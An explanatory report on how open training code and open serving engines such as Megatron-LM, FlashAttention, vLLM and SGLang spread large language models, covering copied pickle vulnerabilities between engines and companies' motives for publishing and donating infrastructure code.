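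EleutherAI is better evidence because it had engineers working on the model but lacked the chips. Shevlane recounts that Google's programme of free TPU time could not supply enough computing power, and that by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company moving into cloud computing, offered free use of its GPUs. In return, EleutherAI would test them and work out what hardware such training required. The global chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's orders, and in April 2021 Leahy still named hardware as the bottleneck. GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released in February 2022, had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

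The effect of expertise is harder to separate from that of money. Cottier found no team of fewer than ten people that had built a GPT-3-like model, with the possible exception of BLOOM's, which had contributors at many institutions. Cottier estimates that a developer with about $10 million for compute could afford failed runs and inefficient training, and would need only about four people with two years' combined experience of training models with a billion parameters or more, while a developer with $2 million would have needed people and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had.

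### What helped them

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that made building similar models easier or more likely, followed by sponsored compute and then open training tools. Publicity ranks first because Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips for such a model but had not seen how useful it would be. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" there. Sponsored compute mattered most to groups with little money. It included CoreWeave's GPUs and the €3 million that French research agencies provided for training BLOOM on a public supercomputer.

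Open tools come third, but many developers used them:

| Model | Developer | Public training software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Megatron-LM |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | MindSpore |
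| Gopher and Chinchilla | DeepMind | JAX, Haiku |
| PaLM | Google | JAX, T5X |

Meta and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells access to its models, built on Nvidia's framework even though they could afford to pay engineers to write their own. Google and DeepMind used their own company's software, which was also public but less specialised for training language models. Megatron-Turing NLG is weak evidence of how code spreads, since its developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, had themselves written the two tools they used, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed.

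Sid Black, a lead contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and took a lot of time to use and extend. But Black also called Megatron-LM "really fast" and was glad to have both tools. Black estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had enough skill to copy GPT-3 and lacked only compute. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because a team that had never attempted a run of that size would probably have met problems it did not foresee.

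### How much time the code saved

None of these projects shows what would have happened without Megatron-LM, and Cottier found its effect difficult to quantify. Cottier did estimate how much sooner the copies would have arrived if OpenAI had published GPT-3's own training code. The estimates are two months for GPT-NeoX-20B (with an interval of one to six months) and two weeks for OPT-175B (one to six weeks). Cottier based the first mainly on how long EleutherAI's volunteers, most of them far from full-time, worked on their code, which was more than a year. For the second, Cottier assumed that Meta, with more and better-trained staff, depended less on other people's code.

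Cottier expected that training code released a year or more after a model would speed up the leading developers' next releases by a month at most, because they had private code that did the same job.

These are judgements, and the study is inconsistent about some of them. EleutherAI copied many of GPT-3's published training settings and so avoided a search for good ones. Cottier estimates in the study's summary that this saved a month, but in a longer chapter that it saved two weeks. Cottier also rates open tools five out of five for their part in spreading GPT-3-like models, but ranks software tools and training code last among the things whose publication could do harm, after insights, data and models. The two rankings measure different things, but it is hard to tell from them how much the tools mattered.

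The sample is biased because a project that gave up early for lack of software would have left little trace, and Cottier didn't search systematically for failures. Rethink Priorities lists other limits, including the small number of cases and conclusions that often rest on argument and intuition. The evidence does support the narrower claim that several organisations able to pay for a training run of this size preferred public code to writing their own. It also shows that EleutherAI, with the same code, could not build a full-sized model while it lacked chips.

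Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022, and the rankings apply to that period, when few engineers had trained a model with more than 100 billion parameters. By 2026, Reflection was using its modified copy of Megatron-LM for a training run with about ten times as much computation as GPT-3's.

### The diffusion cascade

Cottier argues more broadly that a closed model spreads as developers publish related work, a process Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade". At first, only one developer has all the knowledge and resources to make the model. Other developers then publish tools, data, smaller models and details of their methods, each of which gives the next developer something it lacked.

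Meta's OPT-175B built on a series of open releases that began with GPT-2. Nvidia based its first Megatron model closely on GPT-2 and published the code. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper then showed what a much larger version could do, but did not include the software. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues supplied much of what was missing with an improved Megatron-LM and rules for dividing a model across GPUs. Meanwhile, EleutherAI had assembled the Pile, a large public collection of text, without any funding. Meta used part of the Pile and much of Nvidia's code to train OPT-175B, then published its own training code. None of this work used the weights OpenAI had withheld. To slow this kind of copying, a developer would also have to withhold its tools, data and parallel training methods. Cottier recommends that leading labs share less of their data and fewer of their main insights.

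The argument is plausible for GPT-3, but it doesn't show that every link was necessary. Meta could have collected its own text, and Cottier is unsure whether the Pile saved Meta any time.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Slowing this spread is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it delays. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which appeared a few months before GPT-3, considers one part of this problem, how publication affects deliberate misuse. Publication helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. It helps defenders if they learn something new that leads to an effective protection, and if that protection is easy enough to spread.

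Many AI researchers had taken their views on disclosure from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Software that detects machine-made speech or text might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call would be expensive and intrusive.

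Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their framework leaves out scientific and economic benefits and mainly concerns intentional harm, so the conclusion doesn't settle whether openness is good overall. They also reject a common defence of publication, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. On that view, Cottier's estimates of a few weeks or months saved could understate the stakes, because each estimate takes everyone else's decisions as given.

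Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Code is most useful to less capable developers, because capable ones can rebuild it from the paper, while weights are most useful to people who cannot afford the training. Cottier's estimates fit the claim about code, with a larger saving for EleutherAI than for Meta, but they are weak evidence because Cottier inferred the difference from the two groups' resources.

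In 2022, someone who wanted to flood a website with false reviews could do little with Megatron-LM's public training code, because training a model like GPT-3 still cost millions of dollars. BLOOM was free to download, and Cottier estimates that running one copy for a day on rented chips cost $240 and could produce 150 million words. For people who couldn't afford to train a large model, public training code therefore mattered mainly because it helped Meta and BigScience build models whose weights others could use, whether to study their flaws or to misuse them.

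## Open engines for running large models, 2022 to 2024

When BigScience released BLOOM in 2022, the price of GPUs was the obvious obstacle to running it. The serving software was a less obvious obstacle, because it left most of a GPU's computing capacity idle and reserved far more memory than it used. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that existing engines filled only 20 to 38 per cent of the memory they set aside for users' texts. By the end of 2023, public code avoided much of this waste, and the same GPUs could serve several times as many people.

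### Why a single user wastes a GPU

An engine answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it runs the model on the whole prompt at once, so the GPU performs large matrix multiplications. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from its main memory.

OPT-13B, a smaller version of OPT-175B, has 26 GB of weights. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the speed of an A100's memory as 1.5 to 2 TB per second, so reading the weights once for each token takes 13 to 17 milliseconds. At 2 operations per parameter, the arithmetic for that token would take less than 0.1 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. A GPU serving one user therefore spends more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for data.

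The remedy is batching, which lets the GPU produce the next token for, say, 50 users in the same step while reading the weights only once. But users send requests at different times and need answers of different lengths, and each request in the batch takes up its own memory.

### FlashAttention

Memory traffic also slowed attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Attention multiplies a token's query by the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives a score for each. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses these to average the values. The scores for a text of N tokens form an N × N matrix, and each attention head has its own.

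Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Dao and colleagues point out that these methods reduced the arithmetic but often saved no time, because they did not account for the time spent moving data. Standard code writes the score matrix to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to compute the weights, writes those out and reads them again to average the values. With 16 heads and a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens, a single layer has about 1.07 billion scores, or 2.1 GB at 2 bytes each.

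FlashAttention computes exact attention without writing the matrix of attention scores to main memory. It splits the queries, keys and values into tiles that fit in on-chip memory. On an A100, on-chip memory is about ten times as fast as main memory but holds only 192 KB for each of the chip's 108 processors. The kernel computes the scores for one tile there, uses them and discards them.

The difficulty is that a token's weight is e^s, where s is its score, divided by the sum of e^s over the whole row, and the kernel can't know that sum until it has seen the last tile. It therefore keeps two numbers for each row: the highest score so far, m, and the running sum ℓ of e^(s − m). Subtracting m prevents very large numbers and makes no difference to the weights. If the next tile has a highest score m′ and a sum ℓ′, the new values are

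m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new) × ℓ′

Suppose the first tile has scores 1 and 2, and the second has 3 and 0. The first gives m = 2 and ℓ = 1.37, and the second gives m′ = 3 and ℓ′ = 1.05. The new sum is 0.37 × 1.37 + 1.05 = 1.55, the same as the sum computed from all four scores at once. The kernel rescales its partial average of the values in the same way.

Dao and colleagues timed their FlashAttention kernel on the forward and backward passes of attention for GPT-2 medium on an A100. It cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though it did 13 per cent more arithmetic because it recalculated scores for the backward pass. Training GPT-2 small on eight A100s took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 4.7 days with Megatron-LM and 9.5 days with Hugging Face's library, and the models were equally good.

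FlashAttention brought gains in training. In serving, its tiling matters most in prefill, when the model processes the prompt, because in decode, when the model generates output, each new token has only one row of attention scores per head. The method required a new low-level kernel for each variant of attention, and Dao and colleagues warned that such kernels might not transfer to other generations of GPU.

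### Continuous batching

The simplest way to batch requests is to start them together and wait for the longest to finish. Suppose four answers have 20, 40, 100 and 400 tokens. The batch runs for 400 steps and could produce 1,600 tokens, but it produces only 560, so 65 per cent of its capacity goes unused. A request that arrives just after the start has to wait for all 400 steps.

In Orca, a research system from 2022, the scheduler updates the batch after every token, removing finished requests and admitting new ones. This method is now called continuous batching. In the example, a fifth user could start at step 21. The requests in a batch are then at different points in their texts, and some are still in prefill. Special kernels handle the different lengths, so the engine doesn't have to pad the shorter texts with empty tokens.

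Orca was not public, so other developers had to write their own versions. Nvidia, which calls Orca's method in-flight batching, reported that the method and better kernels together at least doubled the number of requests an H100 GPU could handle.

### The KV cache and PagedAttention

Continuous batching fills the places in a batch, but memory limits how many places there are. The KV cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, which do not change as an answer grows. Its size is

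bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads of size 128 and 2-byte numbers needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up 3.3 GB.

OPT-13B has only 40 layers but needs about 0.8 MB of KV cache per token, because its heads have 5,120 numbers in total, compared with 1,024 for the other model's KV heads. Many later models let several query heads share one KV head, which shrinks the cache and, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains, also reduces the data that attention has to move.

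On an A100 with 40 GB, OPT-13B leaves about 12 GB for the cache, enough for 15,700 tokens. Earlier engines stored each request's cache in one contiguous block of memory. Because an answer's length was not known in advance, they reserved space for the longest text the model allowed, 2,048 tokens for OPT. Only seven requests fit at once, even if most ended after a hundred tokens.

Kwon and colleagues based their solution, PagedAttention, on the way operating systems have long divided a computer's memory into small pages. Their engine, vLLM, divides the cache into equal-sized blocks that can be anywhere in memory, and keeps a table for each request that lists its blocks in order. In their example, a block holds four tokens and the prompt has seven. The engine puts the first four tokens in block 7 of the GPU's memory and the other three in block 1. The first new token fills block 1, so the engine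 takes any free block, here block 3, for the next one and adds that block to the table. During attention, the kernel looks up the blocks in the table and reads them one after another.

In vLLM, a request wastes at most part of its last block of cache memory. A block holds 16 tokens by default, which takes about 12 MB for OPT-13B, while an engine that reserved memory for the maximum length could waste more than a gigabyte. When memory runs out, vLLM pauses the newest requests and either moves their caches to the server's ordinary memory or deletes them. It can rebuild a deleted cache quickly because it processes the prompt and the unfinished answer together, as in prefill.

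Requests can also share blocks. If a user asks for several answers to the same prompt, the answers' tables all point to one copy of the prompt, and vLLM copies a block only when one of the answers has to change it. In tests with short prompts, this saved 6 to 10 per cent of the cache for independent answers. It saved more, 38 to 55 per cent, for beam search, which develops several candidate answers in parallel, because those candidates have more text in common.

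Kwon and colleagues tested OPT models with 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters on A100s, with requests modelled on real ChatGPT conversations. They raised the rate of requests until waiting times grew sharply. At similar waiting times, vLLM handled 2.7 to 8 times as many requests as a version of Orca that always reserved memory for the maximum length, and up to 22 times as many as FasterTransformer, an earlier Nvidia engine. FasterTransformer wasted memory in much the same way but also lacked Orca's continuous batching, so the gap between 8 and 22 gives a rough idea of how much continuous batching helped.

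vLLM's developers had to write the Orca versions themselves, which makes the comparison less certain. Their most cautious figure is that vLLM handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests as a version of Orca that was given the length of every answer beforehand, which no real system could know. The gain nearly disappeared for the largest model with short texts, because that test had 264 GB for the cache and memory was no longer the limit.

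PagedAttention's block lookups made vLLM's attention kernel 20 to 26 per cent slower than FasterTransformer's, a slowdown Kwon and colleagues considered small because it affected only one operation. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues were more critical in *vAttention* (2024). They pointed out that PagedAttention requires developers to rewrite attention kernels, and that FlashAttention-3 launched without support for it. They measured vLLM's kernel at up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, and proposed a way to allocate memory on demand without PagedAttention.

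### Prefix reuse

In its chatbot test, vLLM discarded the cache after each reply, so the user's next message required a new prefill of the whole conversation. Many requests also begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. At 0.33 MB per token, the cache for 2,000 tokens of instructions takes up about 0.66 GB, and separate copies for a hundred users would take up 66 GB. The operator of a vLLM server could store the cache for such a text in advance, but had to specify which text to store.

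*SGLang* (2023) automated the reuse of cached keys and values between requests that begin with the same text. The engine keeps the caches of finished requests in a radix tree, where texts share a path until they differ. When a request arrives, the engine follows the tree from the first token to find the longest match. It reuses the stored keys and values up to that point, runs prefill on the rest and adds the new part as a branch. If memory is short, it deletes the end of the branch that has gone unused the longest, but keeps anything a running request needs. Because deletion starts at the ends of branches, shared beginnings tend to stay cached longest.

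The order of requests also matters, because an engine that switches between unrelated texts keeps deleting cached results it will soon need. SGLang therefore starts with the waiting requests that have the longest match with cached text. Its developers proved that this order gives the most reuse possible for a fixed set of requests, provided the cache can hold the longest request. On a busy public server, however, a request with no match could wait indefinitely, and the developers left that problem for later.

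SGLang's developers compared it with vLLM 0.2.5 and with two languages for programming models, Guidance and LMQL, using Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and the MoE model Mixtral-8x7B. SGLang completed up to 6.4 times as many tasks per second, but that figure includes gains from improvements other than reuse, such as outputting several tokens at once where a required format leaves only one possibility. Conversations with long answers gained almost nothing, because reuse shortens prefill and they spend most of their time in decode. The developers used an older version of vLLM because a newer one already included part of their method as an experimental feature.

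The gains in actual use were smaller. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, ran SGLang for a month. The engine found 74 per cent of prompt tokens in the cache for Vicuna-33B and 52 per cent for a model that also reads images. For Vicuna, the first token of an answer arrived 1.7 times as fast on average. In a 74.3-second test with nothing to reuse, the engine spent 0.2 seconds managing the tree.

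Reuse stops at the first token that differs, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so the same paragraph has a different cache after a different opening. An earlier system, PromptCache, reused the cache for such paragraphs anyway, which could reduce accuracy by up to 43 per cent according to *SGLang*. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a patch to SGLang that reuses text after the first difference.

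### Universities, Nvidia and open weights

Most of this work came from universities. Dao and several co-authors were at Stanford, vLLM came from a Berkeley laboratory, and SGLang's developers were mainly at Stanford, Berkeley, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Texas A&M. Lianmin Zheng worked on both vLLM and SGLang.

Chatbot Arena gave vLLM its first large test. LMSYS, the academic group behind the site, had a limited number of GPUs from university sponsors and could not keep up with the traffic. Kwon, Li and colleagues announced the engine in a June 2023 post, *vLLM*. They report that LMSYS had switched to it in April and halved the number of GPUs it needed to handle that traffic, which averaged 30,000 requests a day. The post also advertises speeds up to 24 times those of Hugging Face's general library, but vLLM was only 2.2 to 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face's dedicated serving engine.

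Nvidia published its TensorRT-LLM engine in October 2023, with FlashAttention kernels, in-flight batching and, according to Nvidia's release post, paged attention. Dao and colleagues had started FlashAttention from an attention kernel in an Nvidia repository, and vLLM's developers had adapted their attention kernel from Nvidia's FasterTransformer. In an Nvidia test that summarised articles with a 6-billion-parameter model, an H100 was four times as fast as an A100, and adding TensorRT-LLM doubled the H100's speed. TensorRT-LLM is for Nvidia's GPUs, while vLLM also came to support chips from AMD, Google and Amazon, according to *vLLM*, PyVideo's summary of a talk by the engine's developers.

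Companies later formed around the university engines. vLLM's creators launched Inferact in January 2026 with $150 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). SGLang's creators founded RadixArk, which announced $100 million in funding that May and named Google, Microsoft and xAI among SGLang's users.

These engines matter most to users of open weights, who have to run the models themselves, whereas the developer of a closed model runs it for its customers. Few of these users could write their own program to run a large model affordably. vLLM supported Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023, the month Meta released it, and users could start a server with one command.

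Open models have since become much more popular. Clyburn (2026), in *vLLM vs. SGLang*, cites figures from Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many models. Open-weight models processed almost 80 per cent of Vercel's production tokens in September 2026, up from less than 10 per cent the previous December. Good public engines make such a shift possible but can't explain its timing, since they had already existed for more than two years. The figures cover only Vercel's traffic, and Clyburn was writing for Red Hat, which sells serving software.

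### A flaw copied between engines

Developers who copy code can also copy its mistakes. A large engine runs as several programs that exchange messages, and a number of engines used the public library ZeroMQ for this. Some unpacked the messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickled message can contain instructions that the receiving program runs while unpacking it, so pickle is safe only if every sender is trustworthy.

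In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models, accepted pickled messages over a network without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach that connection could run programs on the server and steal users' prompts or other data. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other engines. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, lists what their developers had done about it:

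| Software | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer version of its engine, without the flaw, the default in May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Added a check that messages come from a sender with the right key in May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format, in June 2025 |
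| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft, for research) | No fix |

The evidence of copying is clearest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file began with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo says Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. It does not identify a copied file for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM, so their developers may have made the same mistake independently. ZeroMQ's ready-made function for receiving Python objects uses pickle, and its documentation gave little warning of the danger.

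The quick, complete patches that Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind work well when many programs load one shared library, because updating the library fixes them all. Here each project had its own copy of the code, so fixing vLLM did not fix SGLang.

How much danger this caused is unclear. Oligo, which sells protection against such flaws, found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working AI servers, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and an open connection is not necessarily vulnerable. The company demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no real-world attacks.

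SGLang still had the problem in 2026. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) describes a flaw of the same type, disclosed in March, in the part of the engine that generates images and other media. Version 0.5.10 fixed it. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, noted that attackers could exploit SGLang's use of pickle only if operators had switched on certain features. In July the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE listed another case, *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), in a backup system for MoE models.

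## Why companies publish infrastructure code and what leading labs keep, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, companies that gave away AI software often said they were democratising AI. Meta, for example, promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) that a new non-profit home for PyTorch would "democratize access" to AI tools. Yet the strongest models were closed, including some from the companies that published the most software. Google had released the general machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and JAX, but not the weights of PaLM, the language model it trained with JAX. Interviews with developers and records of who wrote PyTorch's code have since pointed to more commercial motives.

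### Selling the chips

Giving away software can be profitable for a company that sells what the software runs on. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Nvidia gives away Megatron Core, which is used for training, and Dynamo, which coordinates serving engines across many GPUs, and it sells the GPUs. Better software also lets customers do the same job with fewer chips, so giving it away is profitable for Nvidia only if they use the savings to do more.

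In October 2026 Nvidia published all the code for Run:ai, a program that shares a cluster's GPUs among many users. It had bought the program's developer in 2024. The main parts include a scheduler that assigns jobs to chips, a tool that divides one GPU among several jobs, and quotas for teams (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers no longer need a paid subscription, but the free version comes without Nvidia's support. Eight companies, including the GPU cloud providers Crusoe and Nebius, are building Run:ai into their own products. Nvidia says it wants to help such partners launch products faster and get more work out of their GPUs. Nvidia doesn't mention selling more chips in the announcement, but the tool for dividing a GPU depends on CUDA, which is proprietary and works only with Nvidia's hardware.

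Google's open code complements its TPUs, which it rents to cloud customers. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue that Google designed TensorFlow to run easily on TPUs so that developers would use its paid cloud. Google now makes a similar offer with JAX and MaxText, a public training framework written in JAX, although both also run on GPUs.

Huawei has the harder task of winning developers over from Nvidia. In 2025, under American chip controls, it announced that it would open-source CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. It also adapts PyTorch to its Ascend chips, so that developers who can keep their existing PyTorch code have one less reason to avoid Ascend. In the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Huawei's Fred Li describes the goal as "the same PyTorch experience whichever accelerator they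 reach for".

### Sharing work and setting standards

Other companies publish code to share the work of maintaining it. Any change to PyTorch can break it on one of the many chips it supports, so its developers run automatic tests on real hardware. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) credits Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia with engineering work, hardware or operational help for these tests, some of it still in preparation. AMD and Intel also benefit directly, because tests on their chips can catch problems before they reach customers.

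A company may also want others to adopt its design as a standard, as OpenAI did in May 2026 with MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection), a protocol for moving data between GPUs. OpenAI developed MRC with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), all the GPUs in a training run work in step, so one late transfer can leave thousands of them idle, and before MRC a single broken link could crash the whole job.

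MRC spreads the packets of each transfer over hundreds of network paths, whereas the older design used only one. Packets can arrive out of order, but each carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving network card can store the data immediately. If a packet goes missing, MRC stops using that path, resends the data and later tests whether the path has recovered. MRC routes around the failure in microseconds, while a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to find new routes.

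OpenAI also splits each 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit links, each to a separate network. A switch with 64 ports at the higher speed can have 512 at the lower one. In a two-tier network, each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the upper switches, and each upper switch has one link to every lower switch. With n ports per switch, the network can therefore connect

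n × (n ÷ 2) GPUs

A two-tier network can connect up to 2,048 GPUs with 64-port switches and 131,072 with 512-port switches, which matches OpenAI's figure of about 131,000. At the higher port speed, the same cluster would need three or four tiers, with more parts to buy, power and repair.

OpenAI published the specification through the Open Compute Project, an organisation that shares designs for data-centre equipment. OpenAI said that shared standards would help AI systems grow "across a broader partner ecosystem". The company needs a great deal of network equipment but does not sell any, and a public standard allows several suppliers to make compatible parts. The specification cannot replace a training framework, and only the owners of very large clusters have much use for it.

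The Chinese lab DeepSeek has cited reputation as its motive for publishing. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one and earned the company respect. He said engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, so openness helps attract them. He also thought secrecy gave only temporary protection, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept building know-how. DeepSeek published parts of its production code in February 2025.

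### Why companies donate projects to foundations

Publishing code lets others use it, but the company that wrote it can still decide which changes to accept. Some companies later give up that control by donating the project to a non-profit foundation. In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2024) examined 43 such donations to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. Osborne read the companies' pitches to the foundation and their public announcements, sent questionnaires to the projects' maintainers (the developers who review and approve changes), and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees. Maintainers of 16 projects responded to the questionnaire.

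| Reason for donating | Share who called it important |
| --- | --- |
| Attracting new contributors | 100% |
| Increasing adoption | 88% |
| Using the foundation's support services | 87% |
| Moving to open governance | 81% |
| Building the company's reputation | 75% |
| Speeding up development | 69% |
| Influencing industry standards | 63% |

The interviews show how open governance serves the other aims. A maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool, said companies "prefer not to contribute" to a project that a possible competitor had started. Clients of the consultancy behind Kedro, a tool for organising data-science code, asked what would happen if its team disappeared, and a foundation reassured them that others could carry on the work.

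A maintainer of ONNX-MLIR, which translates models into code for particular chips, said that successful open-source work makes developers more attractive to employers and helps companies recruit them. The decision to publish came from developers in 38 per cent of the answers, from managers in 44 per cent, and from people who were both in 13 per cent.

Companies did not always get the help they wanted. One Kedro maintainer had rejected outside contributions because their quality was too low, and Ludwig's maintainer said training newcomers took time and money. Osborne concludes that companies donate software mainly as a strategic exchange of control for expected benefits, though many developers also sincerely wanted to give something back.

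The percentages are rough because one answer shifts them by about six points, and no PyTorch maintainer responded. Several interviewees thought Meta had donated PyTorch to eliminate TensorFlow as a competitor, but they worked at other companies and were guessing. The study discloses that Osborne also worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor. All the donations were made before ChatGPT, when very few companies had to think about serving a large language model.

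In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) compared contributions to PyTorch before and after Meta donated the project and gave up control of it in September 2022. Their data cover 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. PyTorch was already free to use, so the donation did not change who could use it. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25 per cent and stayed higher, while Meta's fell. The total number of contributors grew only slightly.

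The increase came from chip makers, while application developers and cloud companies contributed as much as before. Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what economists call a hold-up problem. A chip maker has to invest in making PyTorch work well on its hardware, and that investment loses its value if whoever controls PyTorch later takes it in another direction. A company that only uses PyTorch has less to lose. The pattern also held when the researchers used contributors to TensorFlow, which Google still controlled, as a comparison group.

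Even so, Meta's employees made over 70 per cent of the changes to PyTorch's code in that period, while employees of the 72 main outside companies made about 7 per cent. The rise of a quarter was from a low level, and Meta remained by far the largest contributor. The data end a year after the donation, before the companies did most of their work on serving large models.

### Who runs the PyTorch Foundation

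The PyTorch Foundation began with PyTorch and nine members: AMD, Amazon, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In May 2025 it announced that it would take in other projects, starting with vLLM and DeepSpeed (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). Ray joined in October (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, 2025). Ray spreads a program from one machine to thousands, and its main developer was the company Anyscale. According to Simpson, the foundation had six projects by December 2026. The two newest were Helion, a language for writing kernels, and Safetensors, a file format for weights.

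Companies pay for much of this work through membership fees. The PyTorch Foundation charges $350,000 a year for Platinum membership, $150,000 for Gold, and a sliding scale for Silver. Academic and non-profit institutions can join for free. Contributors of code don't need to be members.

A Platinum member gets one seat on the governing board and one on the technical advisory council, which helps decide which projects the foundation accepts. Gold members share one board seat for every three companies, and Silver members one for every ten, up to three seats. The charter, in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, gives the board control of the budget, trademarks and marketing but bars it from technical management and from changing PyTorch's licence. But the board can replace PyTorch's lead maintainer if four-fifths of its members agree. Its meetings are private unless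 a majority decides otherwise.

PyTorch Foundation's *Governing Board* lists Joe Spisak of Meta, who is also one of PyTorch's core maintainers. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip maker Cambricon joined Huawei as Platinum members, according to The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*. Nvidia and several companies that want to replace its chips fund the same foundation.

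### Whether open frameworks entrench their makers

Widder and colleagues doubt that publishing this code spreads power. They argue that a company whose framework becomes standard can make sure that outside work fits its own systems. For example, Meta can easily turn academic research into products if the researchers used PyTorch, and students who learn a company's tools get used to its way of working. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told shareholders that PyTorch's wide use was "very valuable for us". A Google engineer wrote in a leaked 2023 memo that the company should "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us".

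Widder and colleagues also question how much a new foundation changes. In 2023 Meta still helped to fund PyTorch, three of its four lead contributors worked there, and the fourth had worked there before. Free software also doesn't lower the cost of computing, which they see as the main reason only a few companies can build large models from scratch. In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*, the same researchers (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) object to applying ideas about openness from ordinary software to AI.

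TensorFlow's history does not fit the claim about frameworks well. Google controlled TensorFlow, which had close ties to Google's chips, but researchers still left it. By 2022 most academic papers used PyTorch, whose maker, Meta, sold neither chips nor cloud computing.

Ports to other chips have also weakened the argument. In 2023 Triton, OpenAI's public language for writing kernels, ran only on Nvidia's GPUs, and Widder and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not itself paid for work to support others. By May 2024 Triton's main code included support for AMD's chips, and Triton's *Governance Structure* listed separate versions for Intel's chips and for CPUs. There is also a port for Huawei's Ascend chips. In July 2026 AMD (2026) described joint work with OpenAI on Triton and on Gluon, a newer language that gives engineers closer control of the hardware. OpenAI had a commercial reason to help,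 since it had agreed to deploy AMD GPUs drawing six gigawatts of power.

vLLM also runs on several makers' chips and has a plug-in system for others, including Huawei's. Support can mean merely that a program runs, but Simpson reports that on one test with the open-weight model Kimi K3, vLLM produced as much per GPU on AMD's MI355X as on Nvidia's B300.

Porting a project does not necessarily shift control of it, though. Triton's rules name Phil Tillet, who works at OpenAI, as lead maintainer and let him settle disputes and appoint or remove the other core maintainers. AMD maintains its own part of Triton, but the core maintainers can overrule its decisions. Anyone unhappy with this may copy the code and develop it separately, but they would have to maintain the copy themselves.

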